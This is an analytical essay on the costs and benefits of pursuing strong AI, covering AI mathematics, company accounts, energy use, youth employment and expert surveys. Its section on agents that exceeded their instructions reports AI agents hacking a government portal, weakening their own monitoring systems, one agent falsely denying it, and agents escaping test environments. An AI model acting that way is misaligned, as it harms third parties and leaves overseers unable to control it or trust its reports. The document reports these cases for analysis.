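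In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved" in the way people say chess and Go have been. They quote Buckmaster, who wrote in September that a mathematician and a language model could now do work like his and Alpöge's in a month, and compared this to Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov. Chess has thrived since that defeat because its audience wants to watch people play. Mathematicians have a smaller audience and depend on universities and governments, which may be less willing to pay for understanding once they can buy theorems.

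### From mathematics to other sciences

Mint suggests that the uproar in mathematics may soon spread to many other scientific fields. Whether it does depends on how much those fields resemble mathematics. A proof requires no observations of the world, so a model can work through thousands of attempts in an afternoon. A physicist or biologist needs an experiment to choose between equally consistent theories. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens trying and failing to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Even a promising theory would still have needed to be tested.

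A mathematician with a Lean proof has a true result that may be hard to understand, whereas someone reviewing a biology paper may face a clear, well-written argument that is false. Kusumegi and colleagues' results are a better guide to that danger than anything that has happened in mathematics, because no program can determine whether a biology paper's conclusion is true.

In some fields, an answer is very useful even without an explanation. Aspirin relieved patients' pain for about 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works. An AI system that found an equally useful drug would be a success even if it couldn't explain how the drug worked. Vane's discovery later helped researchers understand aspirin's side effects and look for alternatives.

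The example of mathematics is therefore most informative about theoretical fields such as theoretical computer science, where people can also check answers by logic and value them largely for the ideas behind them. For psychology, it supports van Rooij and Guest's point that producing the right output is different from explaining something. But it also shows that this point does not depend on their claim that AI cannot match human abilities, because in mathematics the shortage of explanations became acute only once machines were good enough to solve the problems.

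Mathematicians mostly propose changes to how companies and universities behave. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard University to work on some of these changes. Harvard CMSA's *Proofs and Prompts* (2026) lists their five working groups' subjects, including how to evaluate and publish research, open-source tools, and collaboration with AI laboratories. A journal could, for example, require a readable explanation with every computer-checked proof, whether or not AI companies ever reach AGI.

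## What the pursuit has cost and returned so far

Companies that pursue strong AI also sell AI products, and they use the same computers and staff for both. Their accounts therefore show much more about the total cost of AI than about the cost of pursuing strong AI, which is the figure used in the net-value formula.

### Investment and company accounts

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lasting assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720–740 billion. By comparison, analysts expected 21 other large American companies, including the biggest carmakers, railways and defence contractors, to invest a combined $180 billion (Day and Bang, 2026, *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high*).

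Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's cloud computing business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion that quarter. Fitzgerald also counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when it reports its results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google. Amazon justified its plans by saying it expects cloud sales to grow over 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. But executives naturally talk to shareholders about sales, and Google owns DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI.

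The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic are more revealing, because building AGI is closer to the centre of their business. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* describes financial documents that a journalist obtained from OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* analyses the figures Anthropic had to publish before it could sell shares to the public.

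| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.1 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Serving customers | $7.5 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Research and development | $19.2 billion | At least $5.9 billion (estimate; computing only, including internal use) |
| Operating loss | $20.9 billion | $0.7 billion |

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue rose to $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss rose to $10.9 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Anthropic took in about $17 billion and lost $567 million. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* notes that the two companies have calculated revenue differently, so these figures are not directly comparable.

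Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, more than any company before it. Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares (Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO*, 2026). Anthropic's market value was roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day of trading (The Business Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*).

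None of these sums is a cost to society. A valuation reflects what investors hope to earn, and a sale of shares only moves money from one owner to another. Society bears a cost when Anthropic spends the proceeds on things like computing and staff. The company's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 is also misleading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that $72.4 billion of it came mainly from Anthropic's own rise in value. The company had issued notes that investors can exchange for shares, and accounting rules treat an increase in the notes' value as a loss.

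Adding up announcements can also count the same money several times. Suppose Google buys $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, Anthropic pays the $10 billion back to Google for computing, and Google spends it on a data centre. Newspapers could report $30 billion of AI spending, but the only thing built is one $10 billion data centre. The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI* points out that such arrangements make it hard to tell how much of the demand for computing comes from ordinary customers.

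### Separating the pursuit from the product

Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in 2025 at Anthropic and two Chinese companies, Minimax and Z.ai. In half a year, Z.ai spent $183 million on computing for research and $9 million on running its models for customers.

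Not all this research should count as the pursuit of strong AI, because companies also do it to sell products. Anthropic has to train new models to keep its customers, just as a film studio has to make films to sell tickets, and spends far more on making them than on delivering them to cinemas. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi thinks the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and notes that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Under that plan, a single training run is both a step towards AGI and the development of next year's product, so its cost can't be divided between the two.

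We can still put limits on the answer by supposing that the companies gave up on AGI tomorrow but kept their customers. They would save nothing if competition forced them to train the same models anyway, but if they could stop all training and research, Anthropic would save roughly two thirds of its computing bill. The range is even wider if we suppose that nobody had ever pursued AGI, because ChatGPT might then have arrived years later, along with its running costs and revenue. Companies could narrow the range by reporting how much they spend on models they don't intend to sell.

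Future costs will be much larger. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's agreements for future computing at about $800 billion in total. It estimates that the five largest will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in mid-2026. The Understanding AI article *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that the company's revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and that the company could struggle if demand for its products is close to its peak.

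A belief in AGI may help explain such a large bet, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make it. Its revenue had grown 14-fold in a year, and the company told investors that customers wanted more computing than it could supply.

If the pursuit of strong AI fails, society will be left with whatever the companies have built. Trains ran for decades on track laid during the railway booms of the nineteenth century, although many of the original investors lost their money. AI equipment doesn't last as long. About 65% of Google's recent investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have a useful life of six years.

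### What else the money and people could have done

The pursuit's cost also depends on what people would have done with the same resources. Free cash flow, the money a company has left after its investments, is partial evidence of this. The combined free cash flow of the four largest spenders fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. If they had built fewer data centres, they might have paid much of the difference to shareholders, so the money would not necessarily have gone to science or medicine.

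According to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*, heavy spending by AI companies has scared lenders and helped push up borrowing rates. Higher rates make it more expensive to build a factory or a hospital, though it is hard to show that AI spending stopped any particular project.

These figures don't show whether AI has taken money from other research. Direct evidence would have to come from the budgets of governments, universities and charities. Researchers could, for example, check whether funding agencies that started large AI programmes gave smaller grants to other fields than similar agencies that did not. Without such a comparison, the claim that the pursuit of AI deprives other sciences of money is plausible but unsupported.

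The talent drawn into AI may be a greater loss than the money. When Anthropic pays a supplier, the supplier can spend the money again, but a neuroscientist who spends a year training language models can't also spend it studying the brain. High pay shows that AI companies compete hard for such people, but not what they would have done otherwise. Comparing the careers of people who finished doctorates in the same subjects before and after 2022 would give better evidence.

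### Electricity

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption by data centres built mainly for AI rose by 50%. The agency projected that all data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity.

In November the IEA projected in its annual outlook that data centres would use 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2030 and attributed about 75% of the increase to AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI's share of the growth would be nearly 390 TWh a year, more than the United Kingdom uses. The projection could be too high or too low. Shortages of memory chips, power equipment and grid connections are slowing construction, and the IEA expects that some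 planned data centres will never open.

AI pollutes, as Van Rooij and Guest say, but its share of the world's emissions is small. The IEA expects emissions associated with data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or around 2% of the total from electricity generation. Local effects can be much larger. Electricity prices may rise in a region that has to build new power stations and lines to supply a data centre, but they may fall in a region with spare capacity, because more customers share the fixed costs.

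The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. But generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Demand for electricity is still growing because people use AI more and for harder tasks.

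Ending the pursuit of strong AI would save the electricity used to train models that nobody would otherwise have built, but not the electricity used when customers ask for videos or computer code. The IEA's totals combine the two, and Anthropic's split does not represent the whole industry, since a company that only runs other people's models does no training.

### Young people's jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is taking jobs from young people comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford University study of payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers each month. The study divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups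 and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment for this age group in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Studies from France and Canada seem less alarming. The French study is the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), and Head Topics reported the Canadian one in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

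| Study | Main measure | Result for young people |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Number employed | 19% gap between more and less exposed jobs |
| Banque de France | Permanent hiring and total headcount | Hiring fell more in exposed jobs, but headcount did not discernibly fall |
| Statistics Canada | Hiring | Hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure, and there was no broad evidence of a substantial effect of AI |

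The French and American results may conflict less than they appear to, because a fall in hiring takes time to affect headcount. Suppose an occupation has 100 young workers, and each year 30 leave and employers hire 30 more. If hiring drops by 10%, to 27, the occupation will still have 97 young workers after a year, and ordinary variation could hide the difference. If three of those who would have left also stay because other jobs are scarce, headcount will not fall at all. The American gap also came mainly from reduced hiring, and it has had time to grow, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% a year later.

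The American gap is wide partly because young people's employment grew in the jobs less exposed to AI. In Canada, hiring fell in those jobs too, which suggests that something other than AI, such as a weak economy, was holding it down. AI could still affect employment in one country and not another, since employers differ in how quickly they adopt AI and how easily they can dismiss people.

The American data also have weaknesses, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap also shrinks when the data are adjusted for education, so part of it could reflect a poor job market for graduates.

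A slump among graduates probably doesn't explain all of this, though. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, a 2025 paper with later updates, reports that the number of workers under 30 in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 9% between 2023 and 2026. The fall was about 15% among those without a bachelor's degree.

Remote work is another possible cause. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research that found a considerably weaker apparent effect of AI after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar adjustment and still found the gap. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused it, and they found no sign of job losses across the economy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that also found no clear effect on total employment.

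If AI did cause the gap, the main cause would be AI products that already do junior employees' work. The pursuit of strong AI could widen the gap if managers stopped hiring because they expected AGI to make new employees unnecessary. Researchers could look for this effect by checking whether firms cut junior hiring before they had AI tools capable of the work.

### Software and storm forecasts

Customers' spending is one sign of the benefits. Nearly 12,000 organisations now pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, up from fewer than 1,000 the year before. Companies don't usually pay for something they consider worthless, but they can misjudge its value. In a randomised trial, programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had actually slowed them down.

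For customers, one return on this spending may be more output from software developers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with the help of AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is a real gain if the changes were as useful as before, but developers with a target to meet can raise the count by splitting one large change into two small ones.

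Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not keep pace with coding activity either, so users gained less than the amount of new code suggests. One explanation is that people still have to test the code and decide what is worth building.

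The benefit is easier to measure in weather forecasting, because forecasters can soon check each forecast against the actual weather. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). An extra day gives a city more time to evacuate. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry found that in the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones.

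Like AlphaFold, DeepMind's forecasting model is a specialised system, though the company's search for AGI may have helped pay for it and attract the people who built it. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a public body that is not pursuing AGI, also runs an AI forecasting model. AI forecasting would probably have come without DeepMind, though perhaps later or with less accuracy.

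### Agents that exceeded their instructions

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. In June, one agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reports. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

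ABC News described two later cases that are more relevant to the fear of losing control. Agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems OpenAI uses to monitor them, and one agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the agents could simply have been too persistent, without harmful intent, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

These cases show that agents can get around human oversight without anyone telling them to, but not that an agent wanted power or had a lasting plan. As in the argument about the off switch, an agent could disable a monitor just because it is in the way. The behaviour would still be unsafe, since a more capable agent with the same habit could do much more damage. WPXI reports Amodei's warning that, without a slowdown, AI could within months be able to unleash a swarm of agents that takes over the internet.

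It is hard to tell from 19 cases how common such behaviour is, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tasks its agents carried out or how many cases went unnoticed. More published cases could also mean that OpenAI had become better at finding them.

Ordinary demand explains part of this risk. Customers want agents that can work for hours without supervision, so even a company with no interest in AGI would have a reason to build them. The risk is more closely tied to the pursuit of AGI when agents escape during tests of new abilities, before any customer has used them. Reuters reported in December that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which agents got out of a test environment and hacked other systems. But a company that only wanted to sell agents would also have to test new ones.

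## What experts and scientists say in surveys

Most experts in a large 2026 survey expected AGI this century. Most respondents to a 2025 survey doubted that scaling up the methods of the time would produce it. These opinions are compatible, because someone can doubt that present methods will lead to AGI and still expect better ones to be developed.

### Doubts about scaling up

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society, surveyed its community for a report by 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). It received answers from 475 people, about a fifth of them students. Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly for universities and 19% for corporate laboratories, and just over half were in North America.

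Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Scaling up means using larger models, more data and more computing power. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models, but the question covered every current approach.

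The result is often quoted to support the infeasibility claim, but LeCun could have answered "very unlikely" and still founded a company to pursue human-level AI by other means. According to the report's own chapter on robots, there is so far no apparent intrinsic obstacle to building machines that perform at human level in the physical world. The question is also hard to score, because if a system built in 2028 were plainly an AGI, a respondent who had answered "unlikely" could say that its developers had changed their methods, not only scaled them up.

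Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other AI with a body. AAAI warns that this self-selection can bias the results. Such bias can be large. If half of a community doubts a claim and the doubters are twice as likely to answer, two thirds of those who answer will be doubters.

Respondents were also asked to choose between two priorities, and 77% chose designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% chose pursuing AGI directly. This gives some support to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' view that AGI is the wrong goal for the field. But many supporters of AGI research also want an acceptable balance, and the answers do not show how many respondents would stop the research.

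### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and other experts. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

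The institute defined AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Outperforming the average lawyer, accountant and programmer would therefore not be enough. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

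The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. The experts then gave dates on the assumption that it does, and their median was 2050. Multiplying by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

| By | Chance if AGI comes this century | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance therefore does not pass 50% until the late 2050s. This calculation is approximate because the median answers to different questions may come from different people. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

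These answers conflict with van Rooij and Guest's confidence that machine learning will never produce AGI and with Hassabis's forecast that it will arrive in two to three years. They are closer to van Rooij and colleagues' narrower prediction about the next few decades, since the experts thought AGI was less likely than not to arrive by 2050.

The wording of a survey question can move experts' forecasts for strong AI by decades. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When researchers were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The two dates should be much closer, because an occupation is made up of tasks.

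Strictly, the institute's panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists. This avoids the need for a referee, but people may disagree about whether AGI has arrived long after it has. In an earlier round, the institute asked about three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress, and gave no "none of these" option. It had to revise its report because it had misdescribed what the answers meant, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Predicting how other panellists will vote is different from predicting what will happen. Someone certain of slow progress might still expect 30% of colleagues to call it moderate, without believing that moderate progress had a 30% chance.

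The panel also estimated how important AI will be by 2040 compared with earlier developments. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it will match electricity, 24% that it will match agriculture and 11% that it will match the rise of humans. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, so the outcome rated most likely fits their view of AI as normal technology, though the experts gave agriculture and the rise of humans the same combined chance.

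### Anthropic's staff and the American public

People who build AI expect much faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the two groups' answers to mostly the same questions. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026, and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered an internal poll.

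| Expectation | US adults or workers | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |

Anthropic staff and the public largely agree about what AI can do now. About a quarter of each group thought that current AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of the public said that AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

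Working for an AI company can affect how people answer surveys. Staff have a financial interest in the technology's success, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to work there. But staff also know things that outsiders don't. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* notes that staff have larger budgets for AI tools and frequent access to unreleased models, and that manual and service work is more common among the public.

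The type of work explains only part of the gap between all workers (28%) and the staff (75%). Americans in computing, engineering and science who regularly use AI expected it to be able to do 40% of their work by 2030. Comparing the staff with this group instead of with all workers narrows the gap by about a quarter. It is unclear from the survey how much of the rest reflects inside knowledge and how much reflects self-interest. Nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to carry out a scientific study on its own by 2027. Outsiders will soon be able to check that prediction, which may help separate the two explanations.

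IT之家 reports that most of the staff expected American unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, compared with 4.2% now. People who wanted only to promote AI would have had a reason to give a lower number.

The phrase "Nobel-level discovery" is also ambiguous. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so someone who counts discoveries made with AI's help could say the milestone has already been reached. Someone else might require a system that chooses the problem and solves it alone.

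Morning Consult asked the question again in September, the month OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Among 7,613 adults, 44% now expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, NDTV reports. With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about one and a half percentage points, so opinion probably shifted. The proof may have contributed, but Morning Consult did not ask people why they had changed their minds. This is the closest there is to a poll taken after the autumn's mathematical results, but it preceded OpenAI's October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Surveying the institute's panel again would be more informative, because the same experts' answers could be compared before and after the results.

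### What scientists report about AI tools

Scientists who use AI mostly say it saves them time. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research. Nearly half used AI every day.

The savings have moved delays to other stages. About 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. A biologist who can think of ten experiments in a morning still has to grow the cells for each one. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that AI can increase production without removing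 what limits progress. But a larger backlog is not necessarily a loss if scientists can pick better hypotheses from it.

Among respondents who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. Scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions, which fits Messeri and Crockett's fear that AI will narrow research.

All these figures are scientists' own estimates, which can be wrong. METR's programmers, for example, thought they were faster with AI when they were slower. Hall adds that the researchers recruited their sample through online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users. Most of the researchers also worked for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI, although they published both favourable and unfavourable answers.

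Self-selection is more obvious in a study from OpenAI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, report that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. All were users of a free ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) reports that 251 scientists were surveyed and cites outside researchers who object that people interested in AI are more likely to join such a programme.

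Researchers are much less enthusiastic when asked whether AI will improve their own work. In a 2025 worldwide survey cited by Aiken (2026), 58% of researchers used AI in their work, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 22% of the American respondents thought it would improve the quality of their work. A scientist could consistently expect AI to speed up the field without improving their own papers. Aiken thinks incentives to publish quickly make the tools attractive regardless of their effect on rigour, which would explain why use has grown faster than confidence.

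### What the public fears

Anthropic (2026) published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, which the polling firm YouGov carried out in November and December 2025. Job loss worried 64%, and 56% feared becoming mentally dependent on AI. Rogue AI came last among the listed fears, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*. Cures for diseases such as cancer were among the main hopes of 48%.

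The ranking makes it unlikely that talk of extinction has crowded out the public's concern about more immediate harms, which agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. But people can rank unemployment higher and still consider loss of control important. In September 2025, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcast host Wiblin that Americans' apprehension came partly from a fear that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable.

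In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. But about two thirds of each group expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful personal relationships. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that majorities in most countries think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, with the most optimism in Southeast Asia and more scepticism in North America and Europe.

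Public concern is better evidence of what people want governments to prevent than of what will happen, since most people have no special knowledge of how AI will affect employment.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics have been much too cautious. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted future events and discussed their reasons. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

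Experts in the institute's next large survey also expected slower progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened in September 2026. Given that forecast, only the timing was surprising. If the chance had been the same in each of the 15 years, it would have been only about 6% in the first.

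Another forecast had nearly come true before the survey closed. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. In the spring of 2026 the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey deadline, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

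These cases all involve mathematics or software, where AI has advanced fastest. They are a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but a weaker one because the definition also covers managers, nurses' supervisors and diplomats. Forecasts can also be too early. In 1957, Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, which was 30 years too soon.

### Why expert agreement cannot settle feasibility

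Experts' confidence is most useful when they have often found out whether their past forecasts were right, as weather forecasters do every day. Nobody has yet found out whether a forecast of AGI was right, and someone with a good record of predicting benchmark results a year ahead may not be good at predicting an event decades away.

Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence when they rely on the same sources. If 100 engineers agree that a bridge is safe after testing it independently, their agreement is strong evidence, but if they have all only read one engineer's report, their agreement adds little to that report. AI researchers read many of the same papers and see the same demonstrations, so an impressive result or a disappointing year can move all their forecasts together.

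Experts don't agree closely on when AGI will arrive. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median forecast can be 2050 even if one group expects AGI in 2032 and another expects it in 2090.

It is also unclear whose agreement should count. A machine-learning engineer knows what the latest models can do, a complexity theorist can judge an intractability proof, and a psychologist may notice a human ability that the other two have not thought to test. A survey drawn mainly from one of these groups will miss what the others know. People who think AGI is impossible are less likely to spend their careers building AI, so a poll of AI developers under-represents them.

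Surveys cannot settle the mathematical version of the infeasibility claim. Readers can check Guerzhoy's objection to the Ingenia theorem against the proof itself. A sound proof that human-like AI is out of reach at the scale of human life would hold despite the median expert's 80% forecast, and the doubt that 76% expressed about whether scaling would work does not supply the missing step in the theorem's proof.
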